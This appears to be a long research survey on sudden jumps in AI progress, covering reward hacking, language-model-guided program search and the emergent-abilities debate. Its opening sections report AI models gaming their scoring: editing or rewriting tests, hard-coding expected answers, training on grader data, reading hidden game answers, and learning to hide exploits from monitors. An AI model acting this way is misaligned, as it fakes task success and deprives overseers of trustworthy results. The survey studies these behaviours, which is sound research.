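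*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) collects several reports of AI models exploiting their environments or scoring. The evaluation organisation METR found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 30 per cent of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the values that the tests expected, or changed the test files, instead of solving the problem. A 2025 study led by Bowen Baker, who also led the hide-and-seek project, found that o3-mini exploited coding environments without being prompted to.

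*Reward Hacking*, a digest of the *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April, describes two exploits that no earlier model had shown. In one, the model moved work outside the part of a program that the evaluators timed, which inflated its speed score. In the other, it trained a forecasting model on the data that the grader used for testing. Both happened during evaluations, so they show what the model could do by then but not when it learned to do it.

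Training experiments give a better view of timing. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models on medium and hard programming problems and deliberately let them edit the tests, without ever suggesting it. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The same sequence appeared in both models, with five random seeds each:

| Training steps | What the models did | Result |
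| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to about 10 | Often rewrote the tests, but with checks that their own programs failed | Low reward |
| About 10 to 25 | Mostly tried to solve the problems | Few correct solutions |
| From about 25 | Rewrote the tests so that anything passed | High reward, and the exploit took over |

The attempts barely showed in the reward curve during the first ten steps because they failed. Counting them would have revealed them at the first step, but the count would have fallen over the next fifteen, much as the share of citrate-eating bacteria fell shortly before they took over. Someone who stopped counting at step 20 might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

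Models that learn one exploit in training can also use different exploits on other tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a coding model exploited 41 per cent of a separate set of programming tasks after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, up from 4 per cent before. During training, the study's models had overridden the program that checked their answers. On the separate tasks, they instead hard-coded the answers to the visible tests, which a monitor built to detect the first exploit would have missed.

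*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that prior training in good character did not protect OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from learning exploits in hackable coding environments. The measurement was unusually clear because it used tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating.

### Why the score jumps, creeps or stays flat

Training can reinforce an exploit only after the system has tried it. If a model exploits a loophole in one attempt per 1,000 on a given problem, the chance of seeing the exploit at least once is 1.6 per cent in 16 attempts and 6.2 per cent in 64. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes and found that more attempts per problem made the exploit take over earlier.

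How often a model uses the exploit at the start of training does not fully determine when exploits make up half of its attempts. Some models that started with a higher rate took much longer to reach that point. The timing also changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the random seed. Putting easy problems before hard ones made the exploits worse.

The size of the payoff affects both how fast an exploit spreads and how far it moves the score. In a simple evolutionary search, suppose one of 10,000 candidates has found an exploit, the others all score 100, and candidates leave offspring in proportion to their scores. If chance does not eliminate the exploit early, it spreads as follows.

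| Exploit's score | Generations until half the population uses it | Average score once all use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 14 | 200 |
| 110 | 97 | 110 |
| 101 | 926 | 101 |

With a score of 200, the average stays below 102 for the first seven generations and passes 190 within the next ten. On a plot of a thousand generations, this would look like a vertical jump. With a score of 101, the same process raises the average by one point over hundreds of generations, which nobody would notice. In both cases, the best score in the population jumps immediately because it depends on only one candidate.

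In reinforcement learning, a rare exploit contributes to few updates, so its use tends to grow more slowly at first than in this calculation and then speed up as it becomes common. This makes the eventual jump sharper.

Payoff also depends on what the alternatives earn. The training method that Wu and Tang used compares several attempts at the same problem. It takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a share *h* of the group solves the problem honestly, all the programs compile and exploits are still rare, a successful exploit gets a training signal of

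√((1 − *h*) / *h*)

The training signal for a successful attempt is 3 when one attempt in ten succeeds and 0.5 when eight in ten do. Honest solutions and exploits get the same signal, so the model moves towards whichever it produces more often, which on hard problems was the exploit.

Wu and Tang's experiments support this explanation. When they used easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them and never returned to the exploit, but the other, which solved fewer, did return to it. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, and the lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to editing the tests.

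An exploit may not raise the score. If a model already solves 95 per cent of the problems, replacing every honest solution with an exploit can add at most five percentage points, even though the behaviour has changed completely. Some exploits also fail to produce a win. In Feldt's case, by contrast, the exploit appeared so early that the score was high almost from the beginning.

### Games with planted loopholes

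Roth and colleagues built a test with loopholes they had planted, so they knew all of them in advance. They gave language models text-based games such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word, along with access to a set of files. One file might contain the answer, and another the game's code with a deliberate bug. In two-player games, a model could find its opponent's private instructions or a file that changed what the opponent saw. A program flagged each use of a loophole, so no person or other model had to judge it.

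In a test of when models find a loophole, three models each played 20 sessions of ten Wordle games in a row. The answer to each game was hidden in a file, and the models remembered the earlier games. Often a model played several games, winning some and losing others, before it opened the file. After that, it almost always opened the file again in later games. Two other models never used the loophole in this set-up.

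The models' parameters did not change between games, so the shift came from what the models had in memory. Roth and colleagues take the repetition as evidence that the models cheated on purpose, and some of the models' written reasoning describes the trick as a cheat or an exploit. But a model that has the answer's location in memory has an obvious reason to look there again, whether or not it treats this as cheating.

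A model that typically finds the loophole in its fourth game would appear honest in a three-game test. Averaging the win rate over all 20 sessions would also smooth out any jump within a single session.

Reading the hidden answer reliably raised the models' win rates. The planted bugs had mixed effects because some were hard to turn into a win, so a monitor that tracked only wins would detect some exploits much better than others.

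Two other experiments varied the conditions. Models generally used loopholes more as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six, which fits Wu and Tang's finding about scarce honest reward. Models used the file less when it was hidden more deeply. Two models opened it every time when the instructions gave its location and never when they had to look for it. Explicitly forbidding exploits reduced but did not eliminate them.

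In a broader comparison, Roth and colleagues ran 12 models on 21 games, in sessions of three games. The models used a loophole in 17 per cent of sessions on average, with rates ranging from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates varied more between types of loophole, from 4 per cent of sessions for editing the file that influenced the opponent to 35 per cent for exploiting planted bugs. A model's rate on one type did not predict its rate on another.

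Unlike the anecdotes, these figures have a proper denominator. But they apply to games in which a loophole always exists and is fairly easy to find, so they don't show how often exploits appear in ordinary training.

### Rates outside planted tests

Experiments that fail to produce exploits are informative but rarely get much attention. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI tried many variations of reinforcement learning on exploitable coding problems, mostly with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned exploits very slowly, if at all, unless told to look for them. Wu and Tang saw smaller models exploit their tests from the first step, so the rate of exploitation depends heavily on the model and the set-up.

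Developers can count misbehaviour in ordinary use because they have the logs. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. The flags cover more than exploits, and they miss any misbehaviour the monitor doesn't recognise. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Rates measured on models from a year ago may therefore be out of date.

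A low count can also mean that a model has learned to hide its exploits. Deng and colleagues cite Baker's 2025 study as a warning that this can happen when developers include a monitor's verdict in the reward.

Counting exploits also requires defining what an exploit is. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, gave GPT-6 Astra a test of "your ability to play chess" in an environment that contained a strong chess engine. Astra used the engine in all 20 attempts, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answers. Hoang then added a definition that required the moves to come from the model's own thinking. Astra did not use the engine in any of the next five attempts.

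## Program search guided by language models

In program search, a language model rewrites a program, an automatic scorer runs the new version, and the best versions go into later prompts for further development. The scores don't change the model, as they do when developers train a model on coding tasks.

### The loop

*Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (Lin, Nian and Fang, 2026) divides each iteration into five steps. The system picks a parent program from its archive and a few others as inspiration. It builds a prompt from them, and the model writes a changed version of the parent, called the child. The scorer runs the child, and the system then adds it to the archive and updates its rules for choosing the next parent. The scorer has to be automatic and hard to fool. If the problem is to pack circles into a square, for example, the scorer checks that no circles overlap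 and adds up their radii.

Most systems split the archive into several "islands" to stop the search from settling on one family of programs too soon. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* describes the islands in OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Each island has its own MAP-Elites grid and, at fixed intervals, sends copies of its best programs to its two neighbours. This gives each island time to develop its own approach while still letting good programs spread.

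DeepMind's FunSearch (*Nature*, 2024) established the basic loop. It evolved small functions for building mathematical objects, such as large sets of points with no three in a line, and for packing items into as few bins as possible. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), could work on much larger programs. Its early results included an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions. It also improved a bound in mathematical analysis from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

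By 2026, engineers were using such searches in ordinary work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a circuit design that went into the company's next AI chips and a 30 per cent cut in certain DNA-sequencing errors. According to a July 2026 update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), the system is generally available to customers. In November, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) described using teams of AI agents, with computer-checked proofs, to improve quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion research. These announcements give only end results, so the evidence about when improvements arrive comes from smaller studies.

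### One published curve against chance

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports the score of every program in a short search. The task was to pack circles of different sizes into a square and maximise the sum of their radii. Each program's score was its total over 12 versions of the task, with between 26 and 114 circles. In each iteration, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a complete new program, and the system kept it only if it beat the current best. The run cost $27.72.

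| Iteration | Outcome | Total | Main new idea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Starting program | 59.39 | Many random starts |
| 1 | Kept | 59.49 | Disturb the best packing and improve it again |
| 2 | Kept | 59.66 | Keep a pool of good packings |
| 3 | No program | – | – |
| 4 | Kept | 59.90 | Start from hexagonal patterns |
| 5 | Kept | 59.96 | Run parallel searches that exchange packings |
| 6 | Rejected | 59.96 | Destroy part of a packing and rebuild it |
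| 7 | Kept | 59.97 | Use a set of stretched patterns |
| 8 | Kept | 59.97 | Make more exact final adjustments |
| 9 | Kept | 59.97 | Slide circles along the pattern |
| 10 | Rejected | 59.97 | Screen candidates with a cheaper estimate |
| 11 | Rejected | 59.97 | Speed up the final adjustments |
| 12 | Kept | 59.98 | Remove weak circles and reinsert them elsewhere |
| 13 | Rejected | 59.97 | Search over ways of stating the problem |
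| 14 | Rejected | 59.98 | Start from rows of circles |

The starting program had already beaten all ten of the records that the paper's title credits to the search. Its total was about 2.0 above that of the old records, and the next 14 iterations added another 0.59.

This log provides a test of the null model of independent draws. Of the fourteen programs that received a score, nine set a new record, counting the starting program. Independent draws would give 3.3 records on average, and nine or more in about one search in 4,800. Without the starting program, which the language model may have found easy to beat, the probability is still about 1 in 800. The curve therefore has many more steps than independent draws would be expected to produce.

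The steps were, however, smaller than the same programs would probably have produced in random order. Ten of the 14 totals lie between 59.96 and 59.98. If the starting program came first and the others followed at random, the second program would have a 77 per cent chance of coming from that top group, and the curve would rise by nearly 0.6 in one step. In the real run, the climb took four iterations that produced a program, and the largest step was 0.24, because the model was building on its earlier work.

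This rules out independent draws, but it is weak evidence of insight. The system kept eight of the 13 new solvers. If each new solver were a slight variation on the current best, equally likely to be better or worse, the system would keep six or seven on average, and eight or more in 29 per cent of searches. The solvers also start from random positions and stop after 120 seconds, so the same program could score slightly differently on another run. This variation alone may explain some of the tiny late steps.

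### Independent draws as a rival method

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested the null model against ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system. For the null model, they asked a language model for many separate programs and kept the best. The comparison covered nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work, with a budget of $20 per method on each problem. The null model matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A slightly more elaborate method, which showed the language model earlier programs that had run successfully, chosen at random rather than by score, matched or beat it on six.

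ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so a different run might have changed some of the results. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models, which are now old.

The researchers also changed the problem itself by letting the search consider a larger class of functions for the bound that AlphaEvolve had lowered to 0.3521. All three methods then reached 0.3482, a much larger gain than any of them had made within the old formulation. A forecaster watching the old curve would have seen it level off with no sign that further improvement was possible, because the improvement came from people changing the problem.

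The prompt's wording also affected the results. On the 26-circle packing problem, ShinkaEvolve reached its previously published result in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, and in one of three runs with a minimal prompt.

Noisy scoring can add steps to a search's progress curve without any real improvement. Gideoni and colleagues also searched for programs that call a language model several times to solve competition mathematics problems. They scored each candidate on only three passes over the problems, so the search tended to select programs that had done well by chance. When they scored the selected programs ten more times, accuracy fell and the difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent draws disappeared.

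### Frequent small gains

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models on eight tasks, including route planning, finding equations that fit data, and writing rules for packing bins. Each model ran twice on each task, starting from the same initial candidates as the others and producing ten new candidates in each of 30 generations. The researchers called any new best score a breakthrough and calculated how often each run produced one.

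The breakthrough rate was the strongest positive predictor of the final score. It explained about twice as much of the variation as the model's skill at solving the task without any search. Average novelty, meaning how far a candidate was from anything earlier in the run, explained almost none of it. High-scoring runs made small gains often, while low-scoring runs had occasional breakthroughs and then stalled for long periods.

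The link between breakthrough rate and final score is partly built into the measure, because the final best score is the starting score plus all the gains, and every breakthrough is one of those gains. The rate is known only once the run is over, so it explains final scores better than it forecasts them. Two further results are more convincing. Models whose candidates more often beat their parents, whether or not those candidates set a new best, also finished higher. When the researchers had a weaker model write a growing share of the candidates, performance fell steadily on route planning and bin packing, though they acknowledge that the weaker model may have differed in other ways.

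In August, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Relay, Don't Route*, ran 60 searches of 100 generations, with two models on three tasks. A typical run had only seven breakthroughs, and they concluded that progress comes in a few discrete jumps instead of steady small gains. This is compatible with the April study, which compares runs with one another, because a run can improve more often than its rivals and still go most generations without a new best. If the generations were independent draws, a run would have about four breakthroughs after the starting program, so seven is a modest excess.

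### Early gains and late records

In the 60 searches, the first 20 generations accounted for 76 per cent of the total gain with the cheaper model and 79 per cent with the stronger one. Breakthroughs were also concentrated in these generations, but even with independent draws, more than 60 per cent of new records would fall there. A curve that rises early and then flattens is therefore poor evidence that the model can no longer produce new ideas.

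In the planning study, too, most of the gain came early, but in six of the seven problems the last improvement came at iteration 50 or later. The exception was Satellite, where the score rose by only 0.009 over the whole search, compared with 0.484 for the problem with the largest rise.

The two breakthroughs that came latest in their searches were in Childsnack (making and delivering sandwiches) and Transport (moving packages). These were also the only two problems on which the evolved program solved more test tasks than every standard method, by one task out of 30 in each case. The study does not show that the last step produced this margin. Still, stopping all seven searches at iteration 50 would have missed the best program in most of them.

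Late records are therefore common, but large late gains are rare. Lin and colleagues found that their searches improved by a median of less than 1 per cent over the last quarter of the budget. It is fairly safe to forecast that a long search will improve again, but only slightly. Forecasting the winner among several runs is harder. Luo and colleagues ranked ten runs of the cheaper model on each task at different generations and compared these rankings with the final ones. The rank correlation was 0.28 at generation 10, 0.32 at generation 20 and 0.62 at generation 50, where 1 would mean that the early ranking matched the final one. On some tasks, the early correlation was negative.

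### Drift towards standard forms

A model's proposals may also become repetitive. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied this in *Mutation Without Variation* by having a model mutate a small program 300 times in a row, with no scorer, and accepting every valid result. The programs controlled an agent on a grid, in a simple language with commands such as "turn left" and "if there is a wall". They compared the programs both in full and as skeletons, which keep the structure of loops and conditions but ignore details such as which way the agent turns.

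In 87 per cent of 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different program skeletons, so more than 93 per cent of its mutations in those chains returned to a skeleton it had already used. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. Conventional random mutation, starting from the same programs, produced about 143 skeletons per chain, so the programming language was not the limit.

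The instruction had a large effect on the number of skeletons, and the effect was hard to predict because similar prompts could give very different results. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 skeletons, while asking for "exploratory modifications" led to 140. The number also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a single skeleton in some chains, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225. The model comparison used one chain per prompt, so it gives only a rough ranking.

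These chains had no selection, and the researchers leave open whether selection would push the model out of its habits. The result seems to conflict with the April study, in which the better runs narrowed their search around good candidates. Narrowing helps a search refine its existing programs, at least over 30 generations. It may also make structurally new programs less likely, an effect the score would not show until such a program turned out to be better.

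Gurkan and colleagues recommend using a mutation chain, which can be run before the search begins, to choose a prompt. The chain could indicate that a particular model and prompt will produce few new structures, but not which new structure will be useful.

### Detecting a stall

Sander's loop has a rule that stops the search if none of the last four iterations produced a new best, or if they improved the total by less than 0.01. Sander applied the rule to the finished run and found that it would have stopped the search after iteration 9. That would have saved $13.77, half the cost, and lowered the total by 0.006.

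The rule would also have ended the search just before iteration 12, when the model proposed removing weak circles and putting them back in new gaps. Sander counts this among the run's genuine algorithmic innovations. The loss of 0.006 is small for someone who wants a better packing, but someone looking for new methods would have missed one. The test also covers only one run, the one Sander used to argue for the rule.

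Other systems respond to a stall by changing the search. AdaEvolve, which Lin and colleagues built on, gives each island a running measure of recent progress:

*G* (new) = ρ × *G* (old) + (1 − ρ) × (latest gain)²

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old gains fade. If ρ is 0.9, ten iterations without a gain reduce *G* to about 35 per cent of its former value. The system uses *G* to decide how widely to explore. Lin and colleagues added a record of which parts of a program each change affected and what happened to each score. While the search is progressing, the system shows the model how recent child programs compared with their parents. When the search stalls, the system asks for a new strategy and shows the model how whole lines of descent compare with the starting program. Their version reached AdaEvolve's final score on ten of 12 text-retrieval datasets, after a median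 of 31 of the 100 iterations.

In *SpecEvo* (2026), the model combines existing programs, refines one of them, or reframes the problem at fixed checkpoints, depending on how badly the search has stalled. The paper gives examples in which the score rose after one of these interventions, but scores also rise without them, so the examples alone do not show that the interventions helped.

*SpecEvo* also measures stagnation as the longest stretch without a new best, divided by the length of the run. Under a null model of independent draws, this stretch takes up about 62 per cent of a long run on average, so even a very long stall can be due to chance. In Sander's run, the longest stretch was two iterations out of 15.

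A search can also be restarted. Luo and colleagues let a cheap model run several searches in short blocks, and after each block the system continues one of them or starts a new one. It judges a block by how much it improves the scores and variety of a small collection of programs, so a block can rate well without setting a new best. When several blocks in a row add little, a stronger model takes over the collection. This method had the highest average score in 11 of 12 comparisons, which is good evidence that the measure helps to allocate a budget, but the researchers did not test whether it rises before a breakthrough.

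### Signs of a coming step

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a generation's diversity predicts a new best score in the next one. Greater novelty among the candidates was associated with breakthroughs in the same generation, but one generation ahead it predicted them only when the candidates were clustered together. The generation number was also a strong predictor, because breakthroughs become rarer as a search goes on. The researchers fitted these relationships to finished runs and did not use them to forecast new ones. Novelty combined with clustering is a possible precursor signal one generation ahead, but only of whether the score will rise.

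The length of a stall is a less promising predictor of the next record. With independent draws, the chance of a record depends only on how many draws there have been, not on when the last record came. A real search builds on earlier programs, so the length of a stall could be more informative. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) examined why some of ten runs with identical settings got stuck while others kept improving. In these runs, the model always modified the single best program so far. The explanation lay in that program's code and in why the model's changes to it scored worse or failed to run, neither of which the score curve records.

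In Sander's loop, the model's own proposals give a different kind of warning, because the model describes its idea in words along with the code and a person could read about a new method before the scorer ran it. Evolution by random mutation produces no such description. However, the warning comes only one evaluation ahead, and the description is a poor guide to whether the idea will work. The idea of destroying part of a packing and rebuilding it failed at iteration 6, while the similar idea of removing weak circles and reinserting them succeeded at iteration 12. Sander did not test whether a reader could pick out the successful ideas in advance, although the log of descriptions and scores would make this easy to test.

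## The dispute over emergent abilities in language models

In program search, the language model stays the same while the programs improve. Language models also change, because developers build larger ones from one generation to the next and train a given model for longer. Researchers study the effect of size by comparing finished models from separate training runs, and the effect of training time by comparing checkpoints from a single run. A sudden change in one comparison doesn't imply a sudden change in the other, but arguments about sudden abilities often mix the two.

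### Abilities that smaller models lacked

The dispute began over how models' abilities change with size. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a company can use the power law for a language model's loss to estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it, as long as parameters, data and computation grow in the right proportions. Performance on a particular task can be much less regular. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

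They argue that a model's overall performance can improve smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly, because overall performance is an average over everything the model predicts and any one task is a tiny part of that. They say it is unclear when or why a given ability appears. They add that people can type anything into a language model, so its developers may not know about an ability until somebody tries it.

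*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a plot against model size, performance stays close to random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above it. The paper lists more than twenty examples, with the model size at which each appeared.

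One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with about eight times as much computation, and it beat chance. Someone extrapolating from GPT-3 would have expected further scaling not to help.

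The threshold for an ability can change. Wei and colleagues expect better training data to lower thresholds, and one of their own examples suggests that a different model design can do so too. Training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion, but other researchers soon got the same benefit in smaller models of a different design. The claim that smaller models lack an ability therefore covers only the smaller models that had been trained at the time.

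### The same answers under a different score

Schaeffer and colleagues disputed both parts of the definition, that the change is sharp and that it is unpredictable. They argued that many published jumps come from applying a pass mark to steadily improving answers, and they tested this on two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions with four versions of GPT-3. When they counted only fully correct answers, performance on answers four or five digits long jumped with model size. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, remove or change to reach the correct answer, performance improved smoothly with size.

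The researchers also wrote many more test questions, which showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. The rescoring is strong evidence that the pass mark produced the sharpness, because the answers stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that progress was smooth at every size, because the largest version had 26 times as many parameters as the second largest, and the researchers had no model in between to test.

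A second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Jumps appeared under at most five of its 39 preferred scores, and two of those scores accounted for more than 92 per cent of the jumps that a previous researcher had labelled by hand. One gives a point if the option the model rates most likely is correct, and the other if the answer exactly matches the correct text. That percentage would be less striking if most BIG-Bench tasks used these two scores anyway, so replacing the score on the same tasks is a better test. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA, a Google model that showed jumps on multiple-choice tasks, and the jumps disappeared.

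The replacement was the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the ideal value, 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as network size increased. When they instead counted the photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This shows that the choice of score can produce an apparent jump, but not that it produced any particular published one. They acknowledge this, and they do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

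"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also raises a statistical objection. About 220 tasks, 40 ways of scoring them and ten families of models give some 88,000 combinations to search for a jump. A few would look abrupt by chance even if every ability improved smoothly.

### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Alex Tamkin of Anthropic accepted part of the argument but said that some jumps remain under continuous scores and in single-step tasks. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provided the most thorough evidence for this soon afterwards in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions.

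The study used checkpoints from throughout the training of three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The other 28 models varied in both size and amount of training data. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they had reached that loss through greater size or longer training.

On eight of the 12 sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, all three larger models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Most of the 28 smaller models had too little training to rise above chance on these four sets. Du and colleagues therefore found a bend in the curve, which a forecast that extended the flat part would still miss.

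The bend remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on the exam questions with the probability the model gave to the right answer. The Brier score improved before the bend, but this doesn't necessarily support Schaeffer and colleagues, because the score can improve without any knowledge of the subject. Suppose each of four options is correct equally often, and a model always gives the first option a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. It gets 25 per cent of the answers right and has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it learns only to stop favouring the first option and gives each a probability of 0.25, its score improves to 0.75, but its accuracy is still no better than guessing. Du and colleagues found that the Brier score stayed above 0.75 until the loss passed the threshold. Some of the smooth progress in other Brier-score plots may likewise come from models learning to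 guess more cautiously.

Some of Zhao and colleagues' small networks learned to add longer numbers, while others of the same size did not. This is another case involving model size that exact-match scoring does not explain.

### Changes within a single run

The other replies mostly concern training time. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of score explains only some reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks during single runs.

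One of the review's examples is in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions by using earlier parts of the text. Researchers measured this by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a passage from the loss on the 500th. This difference is a continuous quantity with no pass mark, yet it changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while the total loss showed only a small bump. The review also describes a study of one million individual tokens in five training runs. Loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly at consistent points across the runs, which makes random noise an unlikely explanation.

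Kangaslahti and colleagues also used their method of splitting the loss into components on a language model. Some components changed suddenly for groups of similar examples, such as those where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another case, the loss component for one kind of noun phrase fell while that for a similar-looking kind rose, and such opposite movements partly cancel in an average. The groups' ordinary loss was smooth except very early in training, so a user who tested the model on those sentences might have noticed only gradual improvement.

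Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to predict Shakespeare's text letter by letter. At one stage its output went from fragments to recognisable words, and several measures of its vocabulary shifted together, while the loss curves showed nothing unusual. The result comes from one small model and one small text, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

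None of these single-run findings directly tests the claim by Ganguli, Wei and their colleagues about larger models, but Du's result links the two. If loss determines performance regardless of model size, an ability that appears at a certain loss during training will also appear at a certain size in a series of finished models. This holds only if the text and tokenization stay the same, because loss values from different training texts are not comparable.

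### When the likelihood is smooth but the answer is not

Even if the probability of the right answer rises smoothly with model size, a user still wants to know when the model will start getting the answer right. Jason Wei made this point to Quanta Magazine, arguing that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University objected, also in Quanta, that the 2023 paper does not explain how to predict which scores will improve abruptly, or when, so the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense.

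Wei and colleagues had seen the same gap in their own data. On six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps, the loss on the correct answers fell with model size even among small models whose scores were flat. This shows that the models were improving before their scores rose, but Wei and colleagues could not use the loss to predict the size at which the scores would rise.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied where predictability is lost. They used five families of models and 12 multiple-choice tests, and calculated for each question how closely the score followed the amount of training computation. Computation depends on both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, so their data mix the effects of the two.

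On one science test, the log-likelihood of the right answer followed training computation closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 per cent of the questions. Dividing the right option's probability by the total for all the options reduced that share to 40 per cent, and scoring answers as right or wrong lowered it further. The Brier score did no better than the divided probabilities, so using a continuous score was not enough to restore predictability.

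Forecasting a model's multiple-choice score requires forecasting the probability it gives each wrong option as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong one 0.01. After more training, these become 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the right option has doubled, as a smooth trend would predict, but the model now chooses the wrong one.

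### Attempts at prediction

Du's result suggests a simple forecast. Suppose the loss of a model with *N* parameters is

*L* = *L*∞ + (*N*₀ / *N*)ᵅ

where *L*∞ is the floor and *N*₀ and α are constants fitted to smaller models. An ability that appears at a loss of η then appears at a size of

*N* = *N*₀ / (η − *L*∞)¹ᐟᵅ

The threshold η is hard to find because the score is flat above it and the loss curve has no feature that marks it. Even a close estimate may not be accurate enough. With an illustrative floor of 1.5 and α of 0.1, lowering the threshold from 2.2 to 2.1 multiplies the required size by 4.7.

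*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) offers a way to find the threshold using weaker models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. It may let a model solve a set of mathematical word problems that it cannot solve from a prompt. The ability then appears in weaker models, and more fine-tuning examples shift the threshold further. The researchers measured the threshold for several amounts of data, fitted a curve, and extended it to predict the threshold for models given only a few examples in the prompt. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the forecasts worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation as those used to make the forecasts.

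This is the most direct attempt to predict an emergent ability across model size. It predicts when an ability will appear, but only for a task that somebody has already chosen and has examples of. A fourfold increase in computation is also a fairly short range to predict over. The PaLM model that passed Word in Context used about eight times as much computation as GPT-3, which failed it.

Other forecasts concern which of several models will be better. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 different collections of text to test whether small models could show which collection would produce the better large model. On five of the ten tests, the small models ranked more than 80 per cent of pairs of collections correctly on a continuous measure based on likelihood, using 0.01 per cent of the large model's computation. Guessing would get half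 right. Some tests, including one of social reasoning, were hard to predict at every size. Most of the jumps that Wei and colleagues listed occurred in models with more than 7 billion parameters, so success at 1 billion is weak evidence that those jumps can be forecast.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured partial progress on much harder problems. They gave each model an expert's written solution and measured how well it predicted each token. A model that could not solve an olympiad problem might still predict the crucial step when given the solution up to that point. They computed ten such statistics and averaged each in eight ways, which gave 80 measures.

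The researchers ranked 18 models from six families on six tests of reasoning. A combination of the measures, fitted on four tests and tried on the other two, had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual performance, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. Loss was a useful guide for Du because all of those models, unlike these, had learned from the same text. The best single measure, chosen after seeing all the results, averaged 0.62, so a forecaster has to learn the right combination from other tests.

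Patel and colleagues also forecast later scores from early checkpoints, with about half the error of existing methods over an 18-fold increase in computation. These forecasts cover changes during training, whereas the ranking compares finished models. Both require someone to have written solutions to the task, and a correct ranking doesn't show when the best model will pass.

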